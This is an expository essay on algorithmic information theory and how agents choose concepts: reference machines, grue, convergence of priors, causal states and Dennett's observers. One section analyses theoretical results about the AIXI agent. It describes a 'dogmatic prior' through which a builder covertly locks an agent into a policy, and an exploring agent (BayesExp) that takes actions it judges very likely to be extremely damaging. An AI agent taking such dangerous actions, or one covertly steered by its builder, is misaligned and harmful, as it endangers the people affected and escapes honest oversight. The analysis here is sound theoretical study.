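The choice of slack can change how much counts as structure even when the machine stays the same. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes a string whose only minimal sufficient statistic is the string alone, although using the set of all strings of the same length gives a total description length close to the shortest. Suppose the string has 10,000 digits and the total for the larger set is 20 bits above the shortest. Nearly 10,000 bits then count as structure with a slack of 10 bits, but almost none do with a slack of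 30. An alternative measure, coarse sophistication, adds the slack as a penalty to the size of the model and gives about 20 bits. But *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that slight changes in the weight of the penalty can also change the result drastically.

### Limiting the observer's computation

Several of these problems arise because the theory lets programs run for any length of time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider only programs that can calculate the probability of a data set, and generate samples like it, within a given number of steps. From these they choose the program with the smallest sum of length and expected log loss on the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and its expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure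 that an observer with limited computing power could learn, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure what would look random to that observer.

This is two-part MDL with a time limit that excludes the universal computer and its enormous allowance of steps. It also has no slack to set, because it picks the program with the lowest total description length and uses program size only to break exact ties. But it requires a probability distribution over data sets, whereas Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string.

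The time limit can make a great difference, as pseudorandom generators show. These short programs expand a small secret seed into a long string that no fast (polynomial-time) program can distinguish from coin tosses. Such a string has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and seed are enough to print it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to fast programs, the string's time-bounded entropy is almost as high as its length and its epiplexity is close to a small constant, so the string is nearly all noise to that observer. The result assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

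A limit on computation can also add structure to what an observer learns. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and other patterns collide or settle down. An observer with unlimited time doesn't need the concept of a glider, because it can apply the rule to every cell for as many steps as it likes. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with too little time for this would do better to learn the kinds of objects and how they behave. Its program would then be longer than the rule that produced the data. Concepts are useful to predictors that can't calculate everything, and this may be the best answer to the complaint that the universal prior has no concepts.

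In practice nobody can search through all the fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between a network's log loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss started 3 bits per symbol above its final value and fell steadily to it over a million symbols, the estimate would be 1.5 million bits of structure. They also found that reordering the same data can increase the structure a network learns and improve its performance on new kinds of data, even though its training loss gets worse. In such cases, an agent that chose the order only by predictive accuracy in training would choose the one that teaches the network less structure.

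Epiplexity still does not provide an ontology. It is a number of bits, and the program it measures need not divide into parts that correspond to gliders or anything else. Finzi and colleagues also note that epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is relevant to a particular task.

What counts as structure now depends on the observer's time limit and on how one counts steps. Vereshchagin and Shen mention that a computer with one memory tape may need n² steps for a task that takes a computer with several tapes n steps. So two agents with the same observations and aims could need different concepts because one has a faster computer. Neither a time limit nor a type of computer is a moral or practical aim, so this dependence does not by itself bring in non-epistemic values.

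## Do the chosen concepts depend on the reference machine?

Two agents with the same data and unlimited computing time can still disagree about which description is shortest, because they may measure length in different programming languages. The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the length of the shortest description can differ between any two universal machines. Solomonoff gave an early indication of the theorem in 1964.

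Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the proof in a few lines. Let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print x on machines A and B. Because A is universal, some string of bits, a translator, makes it treat whatever follows as a program for B. Let a be the length of the shortest translator. Putting that translator in front of the shortest program for x on B gives a program that prints x on A, so K_A(x) ≤ a + K_B(x). The same argument with the machines swapped gives K_B(x) ≤ b + K_A(x), where b is the length of the shortest translator in the other direction. Neither a nor b depends on x, which completes the proof.

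Suppose that a is 500 bits and b is 800. A string's complexity then differs by at most 800 bits between the two machines, however long the string is. Their universal priors also stay within a fixed factor of each other. Every program for B has a counterpart on A that is 500 bits longer, so B's prior never gives a string more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that A's prior gives it.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, use coins to explain why a fixed factor is a surprisingly tight limit. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time makes a run of 1,000 heads about 400 million times as probable as a fair coin does, and this ratio grows without limit as the run continues. The ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign always stays within a fixed factor, though that factor can be enormous. A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, for example, is about 10¹⁵⁰, and the two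 coins would differ by that much only after a run of some 17,500 heads.

Sorting the hundred animals with ten yes/no attributes into two classes saved about 400 bits. Changing the universal machine can change the length of the program that describes a classification, but it doesn't affect the log loss on the animals. Moving from A to B could lengthen the description of the two-class scheme by up to 800 bits and shorten its rival's by up to 500, a combined shift of 1,300 bits. That is more than the 400 bits saved, so under the theorem the two machines could give different answers about whether there are two classes. Each further animal adds about 4.3 bits to the saving. With a little over 300 animals in total, the saving exceeds 1,300 bits, and A and B must give the same answer.

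### Choosing the machine after the data

Sterkenburg points out that how reassuring the theorem is depends on whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix A and B and then let the record grow, the gap per symbol approaches zero. A gap of 800 bits comes to 0.8 bits per symbol after a thousand symbols and 0.0008 after a million. If we fix the record first, we can find a machine that makes the gap as large as we like.

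Müller constructs such a machine using a string s that records a million fair coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits, so it gives s a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The rigged machine prints s when its program is the single digit 0. When a program begins with 1, it runs the remaining digits on the ordinary machine and prints the output. The rigged machine is therefore also universal, and it gives s a probability of more than ½. Every other string needs at most one more bit than on the ordinary machine. This is consistent with the theorem, because a translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the rigged one has to contain s, and so is about a million bits long. A machine could also make descriptions longer, for example by requiring every program to begin with a billion 0s.

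The same trick works for classifications. A museum curator convinced that the fur seal skulls belonged in six classes could build a machine on which a one-bit program assigned all 217 skulls to those classes. Grünwald's rule that people must choose a code before they see the data would prevent this. But the rule leaves infinitely many machines that nobody has rigged, and these can also yield different classifications.

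### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the best-known disagreement of this kind in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green. An emerald is "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are therefore grue as well as green. Someone who expects every emerald to be green will predict that the first new one examined after t is green, while someone who expects every emerald to be grue will predict that it is blue.

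One might hope that program length would favour green. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two programs in the language Python. A program that prints 0s forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s also needs a counter. But this depends on which operations the language provides as primitives, meaning built-in operations that need no further definition. Suppose one machine has "green" and "blue" as primitives. Another has "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. The program lengths might be these:

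| Hypothesis | Bits on the green machine | Bits on the grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 10 | 30 |
| Green until t, then blue | 30 | 10 |

On the green machine, the weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so "always green" is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as its rival. On the grue machine, the rival becomes "always grue" and takes 10 bits, while "always green" becomes "grue until t, then bleen" and takes 30 bits, so the rival is about a million times as probable.

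No observation before t can change these odds. Both hypotheses predict every green emerald with certainty, so each emerald multiplies both weights by 1. In the animal example, by contrast, each new case added to the saving, which eventually exceeded the length of any translator.

The mention of a time in grue's definition is not a reason to disqualify it, because a speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would have to mention a time to define green. Neth notes that Goodman had already used this point against the idea that green is the simpler concept.

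The first emerald after t shows whether "always green" or "always grue" is wrong. If it is green, an agent with the grue machine incurs a log loss of 20 bits, because it gave that outcome a probability of about one in a million. It then drops "always grue" and agrees with the agent that uses the green machine. There is a different version of grue for every later date, and an agent whose machine has short programs for several of them could go wrong again. But its total extra loss, compared with the agent that uses the green machine, can't exceed the length of a translator between the two machines.

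The invariance theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can change from one machine to another, but not how much its contents can change. Suppose a program that sorts the seal skulls by species takes 5,000 bits on A and one that sorts them by sex takes 5,010, while on B the lengths are reversed. The skulls then have a complexity of 5,000 bits on both machines, but an agent that adopted the concepts in the shortest program would sort by species on A and by sex on B. If one scheme predicts new skulls better, an agent that sees enough of them will choose it on either machine, but if the two predict equally well, the choice will still depend on the machine.

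### Do the differences wash out?

Advocates of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Neth calls this the convergence reply and accepts the mathematics behind it. Any two universal priors stay within a fixed factor of each other, so neither gives probability zero to an event that has positive probability under the other. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then guarantees that, with probability one, the largest difference between their forecasts across all future events shrinks to zero as the data accumulate.

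The theorem guarantees convergence only with probability one, which allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A more practical limitation is that the theorem doesn't specify when predictions will converge. Neth observes that it gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green, however many green ones we have seen, because convergence in the limit is compatible with any disagreement now.

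Neth's main objection concerns the computable approximations that people have to use in practice, such as a prior that stops each program after a fixed number of steps. Putnam's argument shows how to construct, for each approximation, a computable sequence to which it gives probability zero. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to them.

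Suppose Ann treats every digit as the toss of a fair coin, whatever she has seen, while Ben divides his belief equally between a fair coin and an endless run of 0s. Both priors are computable. After twenty 0s, Ben is more than 99.9999% sure that the 0s will continue forever. Ann still thinks the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and gives an endless run of 0s a probability of zero. More 0s bring Ben closer to certainty but don't change Ann's view, so the same evidence drives them towards the greatest possible disagreement. Neth cites a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under another, the first must also give some positive probability to the two polarising in this way.

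Neth's dilemma is that advocates can either keep the universal priors, which converge but which nobody can use, or use approximations, which may never converge. If they use approximations, they can't dismiss the choice between the green machine and the grue machine by saying that enough data will make it irrelevant. They also have to choose how to approximate the chosen machine's prior, and more data may not make that choice irrelevant either.

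One way to avoid the dilemma is to accept only approximations that rule out the same things. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed not to do. Another way is to treat the approximations only as tools for calculation, as someone might use 3.14 while believing that π has infinitely many digits. Neth grants that this would work if an agent could hold a universal prior, but doubts that any physical agent can hold beliefs that no computer could calculate.

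The dilemma removes a guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations usually disagree. If two approximations both give some weight to the process that produces the data, their predictions will converge to its probabilities, and therefore to each other. Ann and Ben would eventually agree about a fair coin, but they disagree about the endless 0s because Ann left that pattern out. Anyone who uses an approximation therefore has to decide which patterns to include, much as Wallace and Boulton had to decide which class shapes to give SNOB.

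Calling a predictor an approximation to the universal prior does not help with this decision, because Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor qualifies as one. We can design a universal machine that, within some limit on program length and running time, runs only the predictor we want. Even Ann's method, which never learns, approximates some universal prior in this sense.

### When a bad machine does lasting harm

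So far the data have arrived regardless of what the agent believed, but an agent that acts can avoid the observations that would correct it. This makes a bad choice of machine much more serious. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined, gives every computable environment a weight from a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI's behaviour.

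Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". It can be built for any computable policy, meaning a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. They add an environment to the prior and give it a very large weight. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero forever. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the prior is still universal.

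The agent never finds out that the threat is empty. While it follows the policy, the extra environment makes the same predictions as the original prior, so no observation counts against the threat. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.001, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent remains 99.9% sure of the threat while it obeys. It will depart from the policy only if it expects to earn no more than about 0.001 on average by obeying.

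Leike and Hutter apply this to predicting binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the policy gets only every third digit right, an agent with the dogmatic prior earns an average of one third per digit, while random guessing would earn a half. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids the problem, because no threat about the future can influence it.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that will take only m actions. The reference machine reads each program's first m digits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. The prior weights all scramblings equally, so every action has the same expected result and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

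These agents can still be good at predicting what they see. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. But it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. An angler who is convinced that a lake is poisonous may become an expert on river fish and never need a concept for anything that lives in the lake. Compressing the angler's own records better would not reveal that these concepts are missing.

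One remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever reference machine it starts with. But BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on what the agent could lose, which code length does not measure.

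### The search for a natural machine

These problems might disappear if some machines were natural and others were not. Müller tried to define naturalness by how easily machines can imitate one another. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single digit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million digits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate.

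To turn this into a measurement, Müller considers a random walk among universal computers. Once a computer has read one digit, it responds to the remaining digits as some other computer would from the start. The rigged machine, for example, turns into the ordinary machine after reading a 1. At least one of the two possible digits always leads to another universal computer, and if both do, a coin toss decides between them. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, that share could serve as the computer's probability. Averaging over all computers with these probabilities would give a universal prior that did not depend on the choice of machine.

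Müller was looking for a stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run shares, but proves that the walk has none. The proof uses an endless series of universal computers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ reads one digit, M₂ reads two, and so on. If all the digits are 0s, the computer turns into a fixed ordinary computer. Otherwise it turns into the next computer in the series. The walk therefore leaves the series with probability ½ at M₁, ¼ at M₂ and ⅛ at M₃. The probability that a walk starting at M₁ never leaves is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.289. Such a walk visits new computers forever and never comes back, and a 29% chance of this is enough to rule out a stationary distribution.

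Some smaller collections of computers do have a stationary distribution. Müller gives an example in which a particular string of digits resets every computer in the collection. But somebody has to choose the collection, and Müller proves that whenever one collection works, others work equally well. You can get them by renaming the outputs with any computable rule that exchanges strings one for one. Renaming changes which strings have short programs, but not which computers can imitate which.

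Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. One physicist might record the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another records the velocities first. The two records describe the same gas but may differ in complexity. The emeralds are a more troubling example. If 1 stands for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, a renaming rule that exchanges 1s and 0s from time t onwards turns a machine with a short program for "always green" into one with a short program for "green until t, then blue". We could not determine which of the two machines is natural from how machines imitate one another.

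Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the reference machine must fail, but the proofs are only about random walks. The renaming argument covers any criterion that treats strings as bare labels, but a criterion could take into account what the strings stand for.

Hutter had suggested a less ambitious test, accepting only machines that have short translators to and from some agreed machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the problem to choosing the agreed machine. Hutter and other advocates have also proposed judging encodings instead of machines. Two machines that always give the same output for the same input assign the same complexities, even if they work differently inside. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing how to write programs as strings of digits, and people may find it easier to agree on which encodings are natural.

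Both proposals are good at exposing extreme bias. Suppose someone invents a programming language in which one letter stands for a million random digits. When a compiler translates the language into a processor's basic instructions, the digits have to appear in full. But both proposals miss smaller biases. The green and grue machines differ by only about 20 bits on the two hypotheses, and a short instruction to exchange the colours after t translates between them. With a threshold of 0.001, a machine with the dogmatic prior can imitate the original machine after reading 10 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to describe the original machine, the policy and the threshold, so it is short if these are simple, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. If the limit were strict enough to exclude such machines, the choice of the agreed machine would matter a great deal.

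In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. This gives strings a meaning beyond their labels, and it would probably favour green, because a lamp that changes from green to blue at time t needs a timer that an always-green lamp doesn't.

The proposal still leaves several choices open. Özkural describes six alternatives to volume, based on energy or on action (energy multiplied by time). Some count only what the device uses to run, and others also count what it takes to build it. A small device might use a lot of energy, so the measures may rank messages differently. One must also decide how steeply a device's probability should fall as its volume grows, and which physical signals count as which letters. If the same letter stood for a green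 flash before time t and a blue flash after it, the grue problem would return.

A physical measure also relies on physics, which people learned by generalising from observations. Someone who does not yet know whether to expect green or grue can't use the laws of optics to decide, because those laws also have grue-like versions that change at time t. Özkural also acknowledges that science has no complete description of how the universe computes at the lowest level. For everyday problems, the agent would need a memory bank of earlier knowledge. Özkural reports that Solomonoff had also found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he considered necessary.

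Another response is to assert only what is true on every universal machine, and stop looking for the right one. McQueen and Müller describe this as normal practice in algorithmic information theory. In their debate over whether an external world exists, one side's theory uses a universal prior to predict what a person will experience next. Under that theory, a statement is a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, provided the machine stays fixed as the data grow. For example, on every machine, the probability of another 1 after an unbroken run of 1s approaches certainty as the run gets longer.

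This practice avoids arbitrary claims, but it leaves an agent with very little to act on. After a run of any given length, some universal machine gives a high probability to a 0 next. No finite number of green emeralds would justify, on every machine, expecting another green one, and no finite number of animals would establish two classes. McQueen and Müller compare the practice to approximation methods in physics, which work when some quantity is small even though nobody has defined exactly how small it must be. Similarly, researchers with a lot of data can ignore the choice between machines they consider reasonable. The theory does not specify which machines are reasonable, so the researchers have to judge that themselves.

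### Knowledge, convention or aims?

People can choose a machine that reflects what they already know. For example, someone who has learned that minerals rarely change colour can choose a machine on which constant colours have short programs, and so large weights. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a natural machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, an assumption that helps with some kinds of data and hurts with others.

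On this view, two agents may have different machines only because they have had different experiences, and they could resolve their disagreement by sharing them. But this can't explain where the first machine came from, because an agent that has made no observations has no knowledge to express. Learning from experience also requires a prior, and a speaker who uses "grue" can point to the same past as everyone else, in which every grue emerald stayed grue.

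A convention is more useful for comparing results. Two laboratories that measure programs in the same language will get the same lengths and can check each other's work, just as they can if they both use metres. Which language they choose hardly matters when the data favour one classification by thousands of bits and the translators are short, but it decides the outcome when a choice between hypotheses depends on 20 bits. Agreement doesn't show that the language is the right one, since a community that had agreed on the grue machine would also get consistent results, yet would expect blue emeralds.

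Someone can also choose a reference machine for the results it produces, just as they can choose a luckiness function for practical reasons. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case, in which the agent's builder can choose the machine so that the agent follows a policy the builder likes, and the agent will not discover this from its observations. The choice then reflects the builder's aims, which may have nothing to do with the agent's.

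But an agent does not need to build its aims into its machine. Suppose a jeweller would be ruined if emeralds turned blue at time t. The jeweller can keep the green machine, accept odds of a million to one against the change, and still buy insurance if the loss would be more than a million times the premium. The fear of ruin changes the decision but not the probabilities. A second jeweller with the same aims and evidence, but with the grue machine, would be almost certain that emeralds will turn blue and would sell every emerald before t. Aims and evidence therefore cannot explain why the two jewellers disagree.

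## What happens when two ontologies predict equally well?

An agent that expects emeralds to stay green and one that expects them to stay grue make the same predictions until time t, when the next emerald shows which is wrong. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar called this kind of tie "transient". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses curve fitting as an example. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. More data can therefore break the tie between any two different curves, but some other curve will always fit just as well.

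In a predictive tie, two ontologies give the same probabilities to every possible observation, so no data can separate them. For example, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that a sensible Newtonian would not claim any absolute speed. Minimizing code length also favors leaving the speed out, because stating it makes the description longer without improving any prediction. Predictive ties are harder to resolve when neither ontology contains anything superfluous.

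Two ontologies can also seem tied when one predicts better, the other is shorter or quicker to use, and people judge them about equally good overall. More data can show how large the difference in accuracy is, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up for brevity or speed.

### Two lamps and three concepts

The smallest example of an exact predictive tie uses two fair coins. Every evening Alice tosses one coin to decide whether to switch on the left lamp at her feeder and another for the right lamp. Let A be "the left lamp is on", B "the right lamp is on" and C "A differs from B", which means that exactly one lamp is on.

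| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

Each row has a probability of ¼. In any two columns, each of the four combinations of "yes" and "no" appears exactly once, so any two of A, B and C are independent fair bits. Any two columns also determine the third. Whichever pair Alice records, she needs two bits an evening and can reconstruct the third column, so neither accuracy nor entropy favours one pair over another.

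The length of the definitions doesn't help either, because, as with green and grue, someone who started with A and C would define B as "A differs from C".

A predictive tie between two ontologies is exact only for a given list of possible observations. Alice knows that the lamps are two separate objects and that C is only a relation between them, because she has seen where the lamps stand and can unplug one without touching the other. The record of A, B and C doesn't include those observations. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin similarly argue that new instruments change what people can observe, so scientific theories that predict equally well today may not do so later.

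The example also depends on the coins being fair. Suppose the left lamp is on 80% of the time and the right lamp 90%, still independently. If Alice uses a separate code for each variable, A and B take 1.19 bits an evening, B and C take 1.30, and A and C take 1.55. The last two pairs take more because their members are correlated. A code that allowed for the correlation would need only 1.19 bits for any pair, so all three pairs still predict equally well. But someone who preferred concepts that can be recorded separately would have a reason to choose A and B. If only one coin is biased, two of the three pairs remain tied by that standard.

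### Two versions of mechanics

Physicists can describe a weight on a spring by its position and velocity, as in Lagrangian mechanics, or by its position and momentum, as in Hamiltonian mechanics. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a 2-kilogram weight moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second. Anyone who knows the mass can convert one description into the other.

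The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian methods start from different quantities. Let m be the mass, x the position, v the velocity, p the momentum and k the stiffness of the spring. The Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy, ½mv² − ½kx², and it leads to one equation, m × acceleration = −kx. The Hamiltonian is the total energy, p²/2m + ½kx², and it leads to two equations, v = p/m and rate of change of p = −kx. Substituting the first into the second gives the Lagrangian equation, so both methods predict the same motion.

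Physicists usually treat Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as the same theory in different notation, but some philosophers disagree. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala report that Jill North favours Hamiltonian mechanics because it needs less mathematical structure. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, argues that the Lagrangian framework is more natural for classical systems. *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics* describes a third position, held by Thomas Barrett, that the answer depends on how one defines the structure of each theory. Under one natural definition, the two are equivalent, at least for well-behaved systems. The rule "choose the theory with less structure" therefore can't decide between them until people agree on how to measure structure.

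The philosopher John Norton doubts that science contains any troubling predictive ties. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) explains his argument that if no observation could distinguish two theories, they would be so closely related that they were either the same theory or different in a way that made one clearly preferable, for instance because the other posited something unnecessary. Norton's argument works well for the lamps, where each pair of variables translates into the others, and for Newton's absolute speed, which is unnecessary.

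Quantum mechanics is a harder case for Norton. In the standard version, particles never have definite positions, while in an alternative called Bohmian mechanics they always do. Weatherall notes that most experts think the two make the same predictions, yet few regard them as the same theory, because they differ on what properties things have and whether the world is deterministic. Some philosophers think Bohmian mechanics is clearly better, but because they consider the standard version incoherent, not because it predicts less accurately.

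### Causal states

Prediction alone can settle more than these examples suggest. James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi study processes that produce one symbol after another, and they group all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the future. They call each group a causal state, although the definition uses only probabilities and doesn't require causation.

Suppose starlings always visit Alice's feeder in pairs, one bird right after the other, while sparrows come alone. Unless a pair is incomplete, the next visitor is equally likely to be a sparrow or the first starling of a new pair. So if Alice has seen an odd number of starlings since the last sparrow, the next bird must be a starling, and if she has seen an even number, or none, it is equally likely to be either species. The infinitely many possible pasts therefore fall into two causal states, "partner due" and "no partner due".

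Alice could also group the pasts in other ways. In this table, memory is the entropy of what she has to remember:

| What Alice remembers | Memory in bits | Log loss per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Which bird came last | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Whether a partner is due | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| How many starlings have come since the last sparrow | 2.92 | 0.67 |

Remembering the last bird takes as much memory as remembering whether a partner is due, but predicts worse. Counting the starlings predicts as well as the causal states but takes two more bits, because it distinguishes pasts that have the same future, such as two starlings and four.

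Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that this holds in general. No grouping of pasts predicts better than the causal states, and any grouping that predicts as well needs at least as much memory. A grouping that predicts as well with the same amount of memory is the causal states under different names, except perhaps for pasts that have probability zero. An endless run of starlings with no sparrow before it is such a past, and it makes no difference which group Alice puts it in.

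The proof works because mixing different forecasts loses information. If a group contained pasts from two causal states, its forecast would blend two different forecasts and so be less accurate on average. A grouping that predicts as well as possible can therefore only subdivide the causal states, which takes more memory.

This is a much stronger result than the universal prior offers. It picks out one grouping, and it doesn't depend on a reference machine because it measures simplicity by entropy rather than program length. But it assumes that the agent knows the exact probabilities of sequences of every length, that these probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent wants to predict the whole future. If two pasts gave the same forecast for the next ten birds but not for the eleventh, an agent that cared only about the next ten could merge them and save memory.

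The theorem fixes which pasts belong together, but not what concepts to use for the groups. Even with two states, Alice might think of a starling whose partner is on the way or merely of an odd number in her diary, and the grouping would be the same. With more states, she also has to decide how to divide them into separate variables. Suppose a lamp can be red, yellow, green or blue, and each evening it keeps its colour with probability 0.7 or changes to each of the other three with probability 0.1. The four colours are the causal states. There are three ways to split them into two pairs:

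- red and yellow, or green and blue;
- red and green, or yellow and blue;
- red and blue, or yellow and green.

The answers to any two of these yes-or-no questions identify the colour. Since the lamp treats all colours alike, no pair of questions does this better than another, so the tie between A, B and C occurs again within the causal states.

The states often divide more naturally one way than another. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) considers data that five hidden processes produce together. A predictor needs 242 dimensions to track the processes as one joint state, but only ten in total to track them separately. The separate descriptions lose nothing if the processes are independent once the predictor has seen the data. Otherwise they leave out correlations and predict worse, so an agent that uses them accepts some error in return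 for a smaller description. The causal-state theorem does not determine how much error to accept, because it compares only groupings that predict as well as possible.

### Dennett's two observers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that such trade-offs can leave two observers with different patterns and no fact to decide between them. *Real Patterns* (1991) begins with pictures of 900 black or white dots. A program printed five black bars in each picture and then flipped some of the dots at random. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, correcting them takes about 730 bits plus a short description of the bars, so the bars are a real pattern despite the noise.

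He then imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects only 5% errors. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his pattern is so easy to use that he can place more bets.

A numerical example shows how both can be right. Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time, Brown is wrong 5% of the time, and each bet wins or loses a dollar. Jones gains an average of 50 cents per bet and Brown gains 90. If Jones can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones earns a dollar while Brown earns 90 cents. If someone charged them for every error, or gave Brown a faster computer, Brown might earn more.

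MDL chooses the pattern with the smaller total of bits for describing the pattern and bits for correcting its errors. Over 900 dots, Brown's pattern saves about 470 bits on the errors. If it takes 600 more bits to describe, Jones's total is smaller, but by 1,200 dots Brown's is. However, this calculation counts the description of Brown's pattern only once, while Brown has to do the extra work for every dot, however many there are. MDL also gives a bit of description the same weight as a bit of error, which needn't match the rate at which Jones or Brown would exchange time for money.

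Dennett notes that evolution has already made many of these choices. A bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater averages over a patch full of ants. He also describes a Game of Life configuration of about ten trillion cells that works as a computer playing chess against itself. The rule for cells predicts it perfectly, but only if you track every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who thinks of it as a chess player can guess the next move in their head, but will be wrong if the program plays badly or a stray glider breaks the machine.

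In Dennett's most controversial example, Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether Ella will kill herself. Each man is right in some of these disagreements, neither can find a pattern in his mistakes, and both accounts predict well over the long run. Dennett concludes that there need be no deeper fact that makes one of them the true description of Ella's beliefs, and that the choice would be up to the observer.

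Under log loss, if two forecasters do equally well but give different probabilities, averaging their probabilities does better than either. Suppose Brown gave one thing Ella did a probability of 0.8 and another 0.4, while Jones gave them 0.4 and 0.8. Each loses 1.64 bits in total, but someone who averaged their forecasts would have given 0.6 both times and lost only 1.47. So Brown and Jones cannot both have the best possible forecasts. But computing the average requires working through both accounts, and we cannot learn from it what Ella believes. Like the universal prior, averaging improves the predictions without choosing an ontology.

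### Can something else break the tie?

When two ontologies predict equally well, people usually choose between them by brevity, speed or ease of communication. Which one is briefer often depends on what one wants to describe. A circle of radius 5 around the origin is "r = 5" in polar coordinates, which record distance and direction from the origin, and "x² + y² = 25" in Cartesian coordinates, which record positions east and north. A line running north, five units east of the origin, is "x = 5" in Cartesian coordinates but needs a longer formula in polar coordinates. Both systems can locate every point, so someone who mostly studies orbits and someone who mostly plans streets might reasonably choose differently.

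Which ontology is faster to use depends on the agent's computer as well as its tasks. Communication is easier with the concepts other people already use, but as with a shared programming language, agreement doesn't show that the choice is right. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, argues that philosophers can use ties between theories to learn what scientists value besides fit with the evidence. Scientists do prefer one of several theories that fit equally well, and the evidence can't explain that preference.

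Perhaps it doesn't matter which ontology the agent chooses. The philosopher Donald Davidson compares rival accounts of someone's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees on one and 0 on the other, but nobody thinks that the scales disagree or that temperature is unreal. Dennett rejects the comparison for Ella because Brown and Jones make different predictions. The comparison fits a true predictive tie much better, because an agent can always translate A and C into A and B.

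Even then, a tie can matter when an agent is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by David Miller in its discussion of how close a false theory is to the truth. Call the weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Suppose the day turns out hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cool, rainy and windy" seems to contain one mistake, and "cool, dry and still" three. In the other vocabulary, the day was hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The first forecast now contains three mistakes, because it implied cool weather that was neither minnesotan nor arizonan, and the second contains only one. Logic alone doesn't show which count is right, because each vocabulary can be defined in terms of the other, as with green and grue.

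Log loss on the whole day's weather would be the same in both vocabularies, but a penalty for each mistaken variable would differ. One could argue that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" describe real divisions in nature and the other terms don't, but that would require another kind of evidence, such as evidence about which of these conditions cause other things.

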